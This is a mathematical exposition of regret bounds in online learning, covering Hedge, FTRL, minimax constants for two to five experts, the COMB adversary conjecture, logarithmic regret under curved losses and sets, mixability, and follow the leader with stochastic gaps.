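Textbooks often write η in place of η/2, which gives a slightly weaker bound. The norm of u_t depends on how one measures distance between strategies. For Hedge, distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and ‖u_t‖ is the largest absolute value of any entry of u_t. The negative entropy ranges over an interval of length ln N. Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff changes neither Hedge's choices nor its regret, and it leaves no entry larger than 1/2 in absolute value, so the second term is at most ηT/8, as before.

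With the penalty ψ(x) = ½‖x‖² and Euclidean length, x_t is the point of K closest to ηU_{t−1}. For convex losses, u_t is the negative gradient, so this is a form of gradient descent in which the learner adds up the gradient steps and projects the result onto K. On the unit ball, with payoff vectors of length at most 1, the regret bound is 1/(2η) + ηT/2. At η = 1/√T it equals √T, which is exactly the minimax regret of the ball.

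The same penalty works badly when there are many actions. On the probability simplex it gives a bound of ½√((N − 1)T). Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 50 for two actions, which is better than Hedge's 58.9, but 1,580 for 1,000 actions, compared with 186 for Hedge.

The first term of the FTRL bound depends only on the learner's options and the learning rate, so the payoffs affect only the second term. The √T rate comes from assuming that every round contributes the maximum to that term. If the payoffs are small in most rounds, or if the learner has a forecast m_t and only the error u_t − m_t counts, the sum in the second term can be far below T. The learner can then choose a higher η, which lowers the first term as well.

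Hedge itself provides an example. Let ℓ_t = 1 − u_t be the vector of losses. The lemma that Seldin proves with the cruder inequality has the second term

(η/2) Σ_t Σ_i x_t(i) ℓ_t(i)²,

and Kandasamy proves the same lemma with η in place of η/2. No loss exceeds 1, so squaring cannot increase it, and the double sum is at most the learner's total expected loss. That in turn is the best action's loss plus the regret. Suppose that there are two actions and the better one loses only 100 points in 10,000 rounds. With η = 0.118, solving the inequality for the regret gives a bound of 12.5, about a fifth of the worst-case guarantee.

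### Why Hedge misses the optimum for small N

If T goes to infinity first and N afterwards, the lower bound from independent coins matches Hedge's bound, so no algorithm can improve on Hedge's leading constant in that limit. For a fixed N, though, the gap between 58.9 and 39.9 could arise because Hedge does better than its proof shows or because a different algorithm does better than Hedge.

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, rule out the first explanation with a simple sequence. There are two actions, A and B. The adversary pays them alternately, starting with A, for most of the game, and then pays only A until the end. In the alternating phase, each pair of rounds starts with a tie. The learner earns 1/2 when A receives the payoff, and slightly less than 1/2 when B does, because A is then ahead by a point and has the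 higher probability. The shortfall is about η/4 per pair, or η/8 per round. During the final run, the learner moves its probability to A gradually and loses about (ln 2)/η.

These are the two terms of Hedge's bound. With 9,700 alternating rounds and a final run of 300, Hedge's regret is 58.2, against a guarantee of 58.9. For a larger even number of actions, the adversary alternates between two halves of the set and then rewards only one action. Gravin and colleagues conclude that for every even N the worst-case regret of Hedge is √((T/2) ln N) to leading order, and that no other fixed learning rate lowers it. For odd N they prove a lower bound √(1 − 1/N²) times as large.

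The same adversary forces just as much regret when the learning rate falls over time. If the rate may vary in any way, including upwards, the proven lower bound on regret drops to about 0.68 times √((T/2) ln N). For two actions and 10,000 rounds that is 40.0, so the bound does not rule out a version of Hedge with a rising rate that comes close to the optimum.

For a given lead, the optimal learner for two actions favors the leading action more strongly as the end approaches. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* describes its rule as probability matching, which means that it plays each action with the probability that this action would finish ahead if fair coins decided the remaining rounds. Suppose A leads by 50 points. With the rate tuned for 10,000 rounds, Hedge plays A with probability 0.76 at any stage of the game. The optimal learner plays A with probability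 0.71 when 8,100 rounds remain, since the lead may well disappear, and with probability 0.99 when 400 remain.

Cover's original algorithm for two actions handles only payoffs of 0 and 1 and fills in a table with on the order of T² entries before play starts. The optimal algorithm in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* accepts any payoffs in [0,1] and does a constant amount of work per round.

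### Exact values for two to five actions

For each fixed N, minimax regret is c_N·√T to leading order, and mathematicians know c_N for N up to five. The last three columns of the table are for T = 10,000.

| Actions N | c_N | Independent coins | Minimax regret | Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 | 28.2 | 39.9 | 58.9 |
| 3 | √(8/(9π)) ≈ 0.532 | 42.3 | 53.2 | 74.1 |
| 4 | √(π/8) ≈ 0.627 | 51.5 | 62.7 | 83.3 |
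| 5 | 45π^(3/2)/(256√2) ≈ 0.692 | 58.1 | 69.2 | 89.7 |

Hedge's bound exceeds the optimum by 48% for two actions and by 30% for five.

Progress after Cover took about fifty years, and much of it came through a variant called geometric stopping, in which the game ends with probability δ before each round and so lasts about 1/δ rounds on average. The number of rounds already played doesn't affect how many are likely to be left, which removes one variable from the problem. Gravin, Peres and Sivan solved this variant for three actions in 2014. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Gabillon found nearly optimal strategies for three actions and a fixed horizon in 2017. For four actions, Bayraktar, Ekren and Yili Zhang solved the geometric game in *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy* (2019), and Bayraktar, Ekren and Xin Zhang solved the fixed-horizon game in 2020.

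Two teams independently solved the geometric game for five actions: Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, and Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos (2026), in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping*. Both obtain a minimax regret of 45π²/(512√2) ≈ 0.613 times 1/√δ. Calder and Drenska worked on the proofs with the AI models ChatGPT and Claude, and reduced the hardest inequalities to polynomial checks that a computer carries out in exact arithmetic. Bayraktar and colleagues start from a randomly moving particle that reflects off walls, and their proof can be verified without a computer. The fixed-horizon constant in the table comes from *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026).

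If one adversary strategy is optimal at every horizon, the value of the geometric game is the average of c_N·√T over its random length T. For small δ the average of √T is (√π/2)/√δ, so the fixed-horizon constant is 2/√π ≈ 1.13 times the geometric one. This ratio holds for up to five actions. For six or more, Calder and Drenska prove only that the fixed-horizon constant is at least 2/√π times the geometric one.

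### The limiting differential equation

With T rounds and two actions, one can work backwards from the last round and tabulate the best play for every possible lead of one action over the other. With five actions, the table would need an entry for every combination of the four gaps between them. For large T, the values in neighbouring entries hardly differ, so a smooth function can replace the table.

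Let x_i be the learner's regret so far against action i, and let V(τ, x) be the final regret if both sides play optimally for the remaining τ rounds. At the end, V(0, x) is the largest x_i. In each round the adversary splits the actions into two groups and tosses a fair coin to decide which group receives a payoff of 1.

How much does the round change V on average? Payoffs to a group raise V by the sum of its slopes ∂V/∂x_i over the group, while the learner's own payoff lowers V by the probability that the learner put on the group. If the learner plays action i with probability ∂V/∂x_i, the two cancel for every group. (The slopes add up to 1, because adding one point to every x_i adds one point to the final regret.) All that remains is an effect of the curvature of V, and the adversary chooses the groups to make it as large as possible:

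∂V/∂τ = ½ max over v of D_v²V.

Here v is a list of zeros and ones marking one of the groups, and D_v²V is the second derivative of V in the direction v. Drenska and Kohn proved that the rescaled values of the actual game converge to the solution of this equation as T grows.

With two actions, the adversary has only one useful direction, so the maximum drops out and this becomes the heat equation, which describes how warmth spreads along a rod. In terms of the lead d, the function starts as max(d, 0), and diffusion rounds off the kink at zero. After time T, its height at d = 0 is √(T/(2π)), which is Cover's value. Its slope at d is the probability that a normal variable with mean zero and variance T is below d, which is the probability-matching rule. With more actions, the adversary chooses at each point the direction in which the heat spreads, and this choice makes the equation difficult.

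### The COMB adversary

Gravin, Peres and Sivan proposed a simple choice of groups, which they called COMB. In each round, the adversary ranks the actions by total payoff so far and tosses a fair coin. On heads it gives a payoff to the actions ranked first, third, fifth and so on, and on tails to the others. With two actions, this is the single coin toss.

Every action receives a payoff with probability 1/2, and the first- and second-ranked actions are always in opposite groups. The argument for two actions therefore also applies here, and expected regret is half the expected number of rounds that start with a tie for first place. Independent coin flips add less regret per tie, because when two actions are tied, there is a 1/4 chance that neither receives a payoff.

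Any strategy that puts the top two actions in opposite groups shares this property, so the adversary only has to choose how to move the other actions to make ties at the top as frequent as possible. With five actions and 10,000 rounds, about 138 rounds start with such a tie under the optimal adversary, compared with 80 for two actions.

Gravin, Peres and Sivan conjectured that the adversary strategy COMB is asymptotically optimal for every number of actions N. It is asymptotically optimal for two, three and four actions. With four, the adversary can do equally well by grouping the two middle-ranked actions against the first and last.

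The conjecture fails for five actions. Chase's computations in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy* (2019) gave the first strong evidence against it. The two 2026 solutions show that the best strategy groups the first- and third-ranked actions against the other three. COMB differs only in adding the fifth-ranked action to the first and third. COMB attains the maximum in the differential equation only when the first two actions are tied and the third and fourth are also tied.

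These solutions do not quite refute the conjecture, which concerns a game that starts with all actions tied. COMB is optimal at that starting point, so a refutation must show that play moves away from such positions often enough to matter. In *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, Calder and Drenska announce a further paper with a proof that COMB is not optimal in the actual game for five or more actions.

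For six or more actions, Calder and Drenska prove that no fixed grouping by rank is optimal in every position. When the lowest-ranked actions are far behind, they hardly matter, so an optimal grouping must also be optimal for the top five. It must therefore put the first and third actions together, against the second, fourth and fifth. When one action is far ahead, an optimal grouping can place at most one other action with it. The only grouping that meets both conditions is the first and third actions against all the rest, and Calder and Drenska show that it fails when three actions lead together. Choosing at random among fixed groupings doesn't help, and neither does changing the grouping as time runs out. The best adversary must take the sizes of the gaps between actions into account, and nobody yet knows what its strategy is.

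The exact constants for six or more actions are also unknown. With six actions and geometric stopping, minimax regret is between 0.615/√δ and 0.706/√δ, according to the bounds that Calder and Drenska compare. The uncertainty matters less as N grows. Kobzar, Kohn and Wang proved that, to leading order in T, COMB forces at least as much regret as independent coins for any number of actions. The regret that independent coins force approaches Hedge's bound as N grows, so COMB's does too, and any relative gap between COMB and the best adversary goes to zero.

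## Why linear payoffs give √T and curved payoffs give log T

With linear payoffs, the best adversary forces regret of order √T for any number of actions. A learner who guesses a number and pays the squared error faces a much weaker opponent, because no adversary can force regret above order log T. Both rates depend on the shape of a single function, the lowest expected loss available to a learner who knows the distribution of the next outcome. (Work on curved problems usually uses losses. With loss = 1 − payoff, regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice.)

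### Letting the adversary move first

Let ℓ(z, x) be the loss when the learner chooses x from a convex set and the outcome is z. The duality theorem of Abernethy and colleagues holds not only for linear payoffs but for every bounded, continuous loss that is convex in x. In terms of losses, minimax regret is the maximum, over all random processes Z_1, …, Z_T, of

E[ Σ_t min over x of E[ℓ(Z_t, x) | past] − min over x of Σ_t ℓ(Z_t, x) ].

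The proof starts with the last round, where the learner picks x_T and the adversary replies with an outcome. Letting the adversary reply with a probability distribution instead doesn't change the regret under optimal play, since the adversary can put all the weight on the worst outcome. Expected regret is convex in x_T and linear in the distribution, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem it stays the same if the adversary announces its distribution first and the learner plays the best response. Repeating this swap in each earlier round, back to round 1, gives a game in which the adversary announces a distribution before each of the learner's moves. Together these distributions define a random process.

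Now define

Φ(p) = min over x of E[ℓ(Z, x)], where Z has distribution p.

For a fixed x the expected loss is linear in p. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so Φ can only bend downwards. If the adversary draws every outcome independently from p, the learner pays Φ(p) per round. The best fixed choice in hindsight pays Φ(p̂) per round, where p̂ is the distribution of the outcomes that actually occurred. Hence

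regret = T · ( Φ(p) − E[Φ(p̂)] ).

The average of p̂ is p and Φ is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of Φ(p̂) is at most Φ(p). The size of the difference depends on how sharply Φ bends near p.

### The tent and the parabola

In the game with two actions and one coin, let p be the probability that A gets the payoff. Action A has expected loss 1 − p and action B has expected loss p, so Φ(p) = min(p, 1 − p). The graph of Φ is a tent with its peak at p = 1/2.

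For comparison, suppose a learner guesses a number x between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of (x − z)², where z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best guess is p, and its expected loss is Φ(p) = p(1 − p), a parabola.

| p | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Squared loss | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.2499 | 0.25 | 0.2499 | 0.1875 | 0 |

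Over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the fraction of heads differs from 1/2 by about 0.004 on average. The tent falls by exactly this difference, so regret is about 10,000 × 0.004 = 40, the same as in the random walk. The parabola falls by the square of the difference, which has mean 1/(4T). Multiplying by T gives a regret of 1/4 under squared loss, however long the game lasts. For independent draws from any other distribution, regret under squared loss equals the variance of a single draw.

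The best responses differ in the same way. As p passes 1/2, the best action jumps from B to A, while the best guess under squared loss hardly moves. (On either side of the peak the tent is straight, which is why a fixed gap between two actions keeps regret finite.)

A convex loss can still leave a kink in Φ. Under the absolute loss |x − z| and a fair coin, every guess from 0 to 1 has expected loss 1/2, and Φ is the same tent. With N actions of which exactly one suffers a loss of 1 in each round, Φ(p) is the smallest of the N probabilities, and its graph is a pyramid of height 1/N. Abernethy and colleagues show that drawing the losing action uniformly at random forces regret of order √(T ln N / N).

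### Ties make kinks

The slopes of Φ at p correspond to the choices that are optimal under p. When only one choice is optimal, Φ has a single slope at p and is smooth there. If two choices tie under p but have different losses on some outcomes that can occur, Φ has a kink at p, and independent draws from p force regret of order √T once T is large enough, as the fair coin does.

In the opposite case, the loss is H-strongly convex, which means that it lies above its tangent at each point y by at least (H/2)‖x − y‖². Suppose also that the loss changes at a rate of at most G as x moves. If p changes by a total of δ, summed over all outcomes, the best choice moves by at most 2Gδ/H. Φ therefore lies within κδ² of its tangent, with κ = 2G²/H.

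A logarithmic bound follows. Just before round t, the adversary's process implies an expected value for the distribution of the first t outcomes. The actual distribution differs from it only in the latest outcome, which carries weight 1/t, so the total change is at most 2/t. The cost per round is at most κ(2/t)², and over t rounds it comes to 4κ/t. Adding this up gives

regret ≤ 4κ(1 + ln T) = (8G²/H)(1 + ln T)

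for every process, whether or not its draws are independent. The argument proves that a good algorithm exists without describing one. At a kink the cost per round falls only like 1/t, and the same sum is of order T, which is useless as a bound.

It is easy to get the curvatures the wrong way round here. Curved losses make Φ smooth, and linear losses give it kinks.

### How the adversary gets log T from squared loss

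Under squared loss, independent draws force only constant regret on a learner, so an adversary must make its draws depend on each other to force log T regret. Suppose outcomes are +1 or −1 and guesses lie between −1 and 1. If a fair coin decides each outcome in a two-round game, the learner guesses 0 both times and loses 2. The best fixed guess in hindsight loses 0 if the outcomes agree and 2 if they differ, which averages to 1, so the expected regret is 1.

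Now suppose the second outcome repeats the first with probability 3/4. The learner can guess half of the first outcome in the second round, which lowers its total expected loss to 1.75. But the outcomes now agree more often, so the best fixed guess loses only 0.5 on average. Regret rises to 1.25 because the correlation reduces the learner's expected loss by 0.25 and the benchmark's by 0.5.

Abernethy and colleagues reproduce the T-round version, which Takimoto and Warmuth found in 2000. The expected value of the outcome in round t is c_t times the sum of the earlier outcomes, where c_T = 1/T and c_{t−1} = c_t + c_t². Regret is c_1 + … + c_T, which equals ln T − ln ln T plus a term that vanishes as T grows. For 10,000 rounds, ln T − ln ln T is about 7.0.

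A simpler adversary does almost as well. It picks the bias of a coin at random, keeps it secret and tosses that coin in every round. After t tosses, the learner's estimate of the mean has a squared error of order 1/t, which lowers its expected payoff in the next round by the same amount. If every bias is equally likely, expected regret is (2/3)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T + 1)), or about 6.5 for 10,000 rounds. The tosses are independent given the bias, but a learner who doesn't know the bias can use each toss to help predict the next.

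The −ln ln T term surprised Takimoto and Warmuth, who suspected it was related to whether the learner knows T. In their paper on optimal strategies, Abernethy and colleagues trace it to the limits on the outcomes. If the rules limit only the slope of the loss at the learner's chosen point, the term disappears. Follow the leader is then the optimal algorithm for quadratic losses, although it can have linear regret on linear payoffs.

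### Gradient descent with steps of order 1/t

Hazan, Agarwal and Kale (2007), in *Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization*, gave a simple algorithm for strongly convex losses. The learner steps from x_t against the gradient g_t and moves back to the nearest allowed point if it has left the set:

x_{t+1} = projection of x_t − η_t g_t, with η_t = 1/(Ht).

As *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) remarks, only the step sizes differ from those of ordinary online gradient descent. For any fixed point x, strong convexity gives

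ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(x) ≤ ⟨g_t, x_t − x⟩ − (H/2)‖x_t − x‖².

Expanding the squared distance to x after the step, and using the fact that projection cannot increase it, gives

⟨g_t, x_t − x⟩ ≤ ( ‖x_t − x‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − x‖² ) / (2η_t) + η_t G²/2.

Now add up the rounds. The squared distance ‖x_t − x‖² appears with the coefficient ½(1/η_t − 1/η_{t−1} − H), which is zero for these step sizes because 1/η_t grows by exactly H in each round. Only the last terms remain, and

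R_T ≤ (G²/(2H)) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) ≤ (G²/(2H))(1 + ln T).

This is a sixteenth of the bound obtained from Φ. Abernethy and colleagues show in their paper on optimal strategies that the constant in this smaller bound cannot be improved.

For the squared loss (x − z)² on [0,1], H and G are both 2 and the step is 1/(2t). The learner's guess is then the average of all outcomes so far, so the algorithm is the same as follow the leader. Its regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 10.2. If gradient descent uses a constant step and relies only on the tangents, its regret bound for the same problem is 100.

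Losses may also become flatter as the game goes on. If the loss in round t is H_t-strongly convex, a bound due to Bartlett, Hazan and Rakhlin limits regret to

½ Σ_t G² / (H_1 + … + H_t),

and their algorithm need not know the H_t in advance. Only the accumulated curvature counts, so having curved losses in every second round roughly doubles the bound. If H_t falls like t^(−a) for some a between 0 and 1, the bound grows like T^a. Curvature that fades as slowly as t^(−1/4) therefore gives regret of order T^(1/4), but once a reaches 1/2 the bound is no better than the one for linear losses.

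### Losses that curve only along their gradient

Many useful losses are not strongly convex. In linear regression, the learner picks a vector x of d coefficients, sees inputs a and a target b, and incurs the loss (⟨a, x⟩ − b)². Moving x at right angles to a leaves this loss unchanged. An investor who divides wealth among d stocks in proportions x has the loss −ln⟨a, x⟩, where a lists the factors by which the prices change. This loss is also unchanged when x moves in a direction that keeps the portfolio's return the same.

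Both losses are still exp-concave on a suitable bounded set. A loss is α-exp-concave if exp(−αℓ(x)) is a concave function of x. For the investor, exp(−ℓ) is ⟨a, x⟩, which is linear, so α = 1. In one dimension, α must be at most ℓ″/(ℓ′)² everywhere, so the curvature may be small where the slope is small. Every H-strongly convex loss with gradients of norm at most G is exp-concave with α = H/G².

Hazan and colleagues show that an α-exp-concave loss at any point x lies above its tangent at y by at least (β/2)⟨g, x − y⟩², where g is the gradient at y. The constant β is half the smaller of α and 1/(4GD), where G bounds the norm of the gradients and D is the diameter of the set. The loss therefore curves along its gradient, the only direction in which a small step changes it to first order.

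The online Newton step tracks how much curvature has built up in each direction. It forms the matrix A_t, the sum of g_s g_sᵀ over all rounds so far plus a small multiple of the identity, and moves from x_t by −(1/β)A_t⁻¹g_t. Steps become short in directions where many large gradients have pointed and stay long where few have. If a step leaves the set, the learner returns to the closest allowed point, with distance measured by A_t. Orabona presents an FTRL version, which replaces each past loss with its tangent plus the guaranteed curvature and minimizes the sum of these parabolas and a quadratic penalty.

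The regret of the online Newton step is at most 5(1/α + GD)·d·ln T. The factor of d appears because curvature in one direction doesn't help in another, so each of the d directions can add its own ln T term. For the investor's loss, Ordentlich and Cover proved a lower bound that also grows in proportion to d, so no algorithm can avoid the factor. The bound for strongly convex losses doesn't have it, because those losses curve in every direction. The online Newton step also takes order d² operations per round, before any projection, compared with order d for gradient descent.

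These algorithms require the curvature of the losses as an input. *Adaptivity and Universality* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reviews universal methods, which don't need this input. They achieve regret of order √T for convex losses, d log T for exp-concave losses and log T for strongly convex losses. Such a method runs about log T copies of the basic algorithms with different settings, and another algorithm combines their outputs. The first universal method, MetaGrad, had an extra factor of d in its regret bound for strongly convex losses, which Wang and colleagues removed in 2019.

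### Constant regret with finitely many experts

So far the benchmark has been the best point in a convex set. If the learner competes only with N experts, each of whom makes a prediction y_i in every round, some curved losses allow regret that doesn't grow with T.

The proof is Hedge's with one step improved. Let w_i be expert i's share of the total weight under Hedge, and let the learner predict the weighted average x_t = Σ_i w_i y_i. Round t multiplies the total weight by Σ_i w_i exp(−ηℓ_t(y_i)). If the loss is η-exp-concave, this factor is at most exp(−ηℓ_t(x_t)). Hoeffding's lemma gave a similar inequality for linear payoffs, but with an extra η²/8 per round, and that extra term is gone. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives

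regret ≤ (ln N)/η.

There is no second term to balance, and η need not shrink as T grows.

The learner doesn't have to predict the average. Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014), in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, describe the weaker condition that Vovk introduced. A loss is η-mixable if, for any weights and any predictions by the experts, some single prediction x satisfies

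ℓ(z, x) ≤ −(1/η) ln Σ_i w_i exp(−ηℓ(z, y_i)) for every outcome z.

Vovk's aggregating algorithm plays such an x, and its regret is again at most (ln N)/η. For the logarithmic loss, the algorithm is Bayesian updating. Conversely, Vovk proved that a constant bound is possible only if the loss is mixable. *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014) describes mixability as a weakening of exp-concavity that is just strong enough for constant regret.

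The largest possible η also depends on the curvature of Φ. For yes-or-no outcomes and a smooth loss that rewards honest probabilities, it is the smallest value of 1/(p(1 − p)|Φ″(p)|). *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (2018) shows that the general version of this formula gives a valid η for a wider class of losses. For squared loss, Φ″ is −2, so the formula gives η = 2, and regret against 1,000 experts is at most 3.5 over any number of rounds. Predicting the weighted average gives a bound of 13.8, because squared loss on [0,1] is exp-concave only up to η = 1/2. The tent has infinite curvature at its peak, so no positive η is possible for it.

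Under squared loss, ties between experts no longer hurt the learner, because averaging the tied experts' predictions does better than following either one. Suppose one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and a fair coin decides the outcome. Each expert loses 1/2 per round on average, while a learner who predicts 1/2 loses only 1/4, far less than the luckier expert. With linear payoffs, predicting 1/2 earns exactly the average of the two experts' payoffs, so the learner gains nothing from their disagreement.

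### Curved action sets

Linear payoffs can also allow logarithmic regret if the learner chooses from a curved set, but curvature alone is not enough, since the minimax regret on the unit ball is exactly √T. The curved set changes where Φ has kinks. If the learner chooses from the unit ball and the payoff vectors u have length at most 1, then Φ(p) = −‖E[u]‖. As a function of the mean payoff vector, its graph is a cone with the tip at the top. The only kink is at the tip, where the mean is zero and all points of the ball tie. With a finite set of actions, Φ has a kink wherever the two best actions tie.

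Huang and colleagues prove that follow the leader has low regret as long as the payoffs stay away from that tip. Let M be the greatest length of a payoff vector, let λ be the smallest curvature of the set's boundary (1/r for a ball of radius r), and suppose that the average payoff vector U_t/t has length at least L > 0 after every round. Then

R_T ≤ (2M²/(λL))(1 + ln T).

The proof uses an exact formula for the regret of follow the leader. With b_t the leader after round t,

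R_T = Σ_t ⟨U_t, b_t − b_{t−1}⟩.

On the unit ball, b_t is the unit vector in the direction of U_t, so each term is ‖U_t‖(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle by which round t turned the running sum. This is at most ‖u_t‖²/(2‖U_{t−1}‖). If the running sum has length at least L(t − 1), round t adds at most 1/(2L(t − 1)), so the total grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. For L = 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, this argument limits regret to about 12, compared with the minimax value of 100.

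A coin-flipping adversary cannot meet the condition. Its payoffs average to zero, which leaves the learner nothing to exploit, so their running sum has a length of only about √t and the average payoff vector shrinks like 1/√t. The perpendicular adversary also fails the condition, because it keeps ‖U_t‖ at exactly √t. Follow the leader then loses √t − √(t − 1) in round t, and these losses add up to √T. To keep the average away from zero, an adversary must keep giving payoffs in some common direction, and the learner can gain from them. An environment satisfies the condition automatically if the convex hull of its possible payoff vectors excludes zero.

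However, the boundary must be curved. With two actions, follow the leader fails on the alternating payoffs even though the average payoff vector stays near (1/2, 1/2), well away from zero, because the set of mixed strategies is a straight segment.

On a curved set, a small error in direction loses little of the payoff. On a ball, for example, an angular error of ε loses only about ε²/2 of it. Suppose the payoffs are independent draws with a nonzero mean. After t rounds, the learner's estimate of the best direction is off by about 1/√t, so its loss per round is of order 1/t, as with squared loss, and its total loss is of order log T. If the loss were proportional to the error, the total would be of order √T. Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, again using an adversary that tosses a coin with a secret random bias. On an ellipse of smallest curvature λ, the adversary gives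 a steady payoff L in one direction and uses coin tosses in the other, which forces regret of order (log T)/(λL) on any learner.

Follow the leader is risky if the learner cannot be sure of the condition, because its regret can be linear when payoffs alternate along a line through the ball. For the unit ball, Huang and colleagues propose to multiply the leader by

‖U_{t−1}‖ / √(‖U_{t−1}‖² + t + 2).

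When the running sum is short, this factor pulls the choice towards the centre, and when the sum is long, the factor is close to 1. The shrunken leader's regret is at most of order (log T)/L when the condition holds, and at most of order √T when it doesn't. Huang and colleagues also simulated 2,500 rounds on a four-dimensional ellipsoid, adding a steady payoff of 0.1 in one direction to the perpendicular adversary's payoffs. Follow the leader's regret grew logarithmically, while the regret of FTRL with a quadratic penalty appeared to grow like √T.

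The later paper *Fast Rates in Online Convex Optimization* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) relaxes the requirements. It considers losses drawn independently from one distribution and needs the set to be curved only around the best point. If the expected loss has a nonzero gradient at that point, the set's curvature makes expected regret at least γ·E[S] for some γ > 0, where S is the sum of squared distances between the learner's choices and the best point. Universal algorithms guarantee expected regret of at most order √(E[S] ln T). Together, the two bounds imply that expected regret is at most of order (ln T)/γ. The same algorithms keep a bound of order √T when the losses are adversarial, and they can exploit curvature of the losses and of the set together.

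Tsuchiya and Ito also cover sets with weaker curvature. In a q-uniformly convex set, the midpoint of two points at distance r lies at least a constant times r^q inside the boundary. A ball has q = 2, and a larger q means a flatter boundary. The regret bound for these sets grows like T^((q−2)/(2(q−1))), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound is logarithmic at q = 2, is about T^(1/3) at q = 4, and approaches √T as q increases.

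## Independent random payoffs with a clear best action

The adversary behind the lower bound tosses fair coins, so its payoffs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and they still force regret of order √T. Randomness alone therefore doesn't make an environment easy. What helps the learner is a gap Δ between the mean payoff of the best action and that of the second best. With a fixed positive gap, regret stops growing, at a level of order 1/Δ for two actions and at most of order (ln N)/Δ for N actions. (Under bandit feedback it keeps growing, like (log T)/Δ.)

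### A biased coin

In a variant of the earlier game with two actions and one coin, action A wins each toss with probability (1 + Δ)/2. The learner follows the leader and splits its probability evenly when the totals are tied.

When one action leads, the learner's total rises exactly when the higher of the two actions' totals does, so expected regret is again half the expected number of rounds that start with the two actions tied.

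With a fair coin, the totals always become level again eventually, but with the biased coin there is a probability of Δ after each level round that they never do. An endless game therefore has 1/Δ level rounds on average, and the expected regret is 1/(2Δ). For Δ = 0.1, that means at most 10 level rounds and a regret of at most 5 on average, however long the game lasts.

### The proof for any bounded payoffs

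The general argument compares the learner with the action that has the highest mean payoff, the benchmark Seldin prefers for random payoffs. The learner's expected shortfall against that action is called pseudo-regret. It is zero for every learner when each action's payoff is a fair coin flip, and it never exceeds expected regret.

Suppose that there are two actions, with payoffs in [0,1] drawn independently from round to round. The better action's lead changes in each round by a number between −1 and 1 with mean Δ. After t rounds its expected lead is tΔ, and the wrong action can be ahead only if the actual lead is lower than that by at least tΔ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a deviation to

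exp(−2(tΔ)² / (4t)) = exp(−tΔ²/2).

A round in which the learner plays the wrong action costs Δ on average. The first round costs at most Δ, and the later ones add up to at most

Δ · Σ_t exp(−tΔ²/2) ≤ Δ · 2/Δ² = 2/Δ.

Pseudo-regret is thus at most 2/Δ + Δ for every T. At Δ = 0.1 the bound is 20.1, four times the true pseudo-regret for the biased coin.

With N actions, the probability that some wrong action leads after t rounds is at most N·exp(−tΔ²/2). This bound is above 1, and so uninformative, until t reaches 2(ln N)/Δ². If all the wrong actions have the same gap, the learner loses at most Δ per round up to that time, or 2(ln N)/Δ in total. Later rounds add about 2/Δ, from the same exponential sum as before. For ten actions and Δ = 0.1, the bound on the total loss is about 66.

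Choosing an action with a larger gap adds more regret per mistake, but such an action falls behind sooner. After t rounds, an action whose gap is well above √(2 ln N / t) is very unlikely to lead, so the expected regret in the next round is at most 2√(2 ln N / t). Summing this over the first 2(ln N)/Δ² rounds gives 8(ln N)/Δ, so the order is the same for unequal gaps. Summing it over all T rounds gives 4√(2T ln N), whatever the gaps are. Follow the leader can have linear regret on an alternating sequence, but on independent draws its expected regret is at most of order √(T ln N). According to Huang and colleagues, Kotłowski proved that follow the leader is the minimax optimal algorithm for independent payoffs of 0 or 1.

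Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, extend the exponential bound in two ways. First, the payoffs may depend on each other over time, as long as the dependence fades quickly enough. The exponent then shrinks by a constant factor, but regret stays bounded. Second, if no payoff has variance above v, the exponent tΔ²/2 can be replaced by tΔ²/(8v + 4Δ/3). For Δ = 0.1 and v = 0.01, the bound on the wrong actions then decays about nine times as fast.

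They also tested follow the leader on forecasts of US economic growth, using 16 collections of 1,000 forecasting models each. It had the lowest squared error of the combination methods in eight collections. AdaHedge, a version of Hedge that sets its learning rate from the payoffs it has observed, had the lowest error in the other eight. In two of those eight, follow the leader did worse than a plain average of all the forecasts. The theory guarantees low regret only if one model is clearly best, which nobody can check in advance.

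### Small gaps bring back √T

Bounded regret for a fixed gap doesn't contradict the √T lower bound, because the adversary can shrink the gap as T grows, as in Dekel and Menon's construction. The table shows follow-the-leader's regret on the biased coin over 10,000 rounds, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Gap Δ | Expected regret | Pseudo-regret | 1/(2Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9 | 0 | – |
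| 0.001 | 39.8 | 4.7 | 500 |
| 0.003 | 39.3 | 12.6 | 167 |
| 0.01 | 34.1 | 25.8 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 23.9 | 23.0 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

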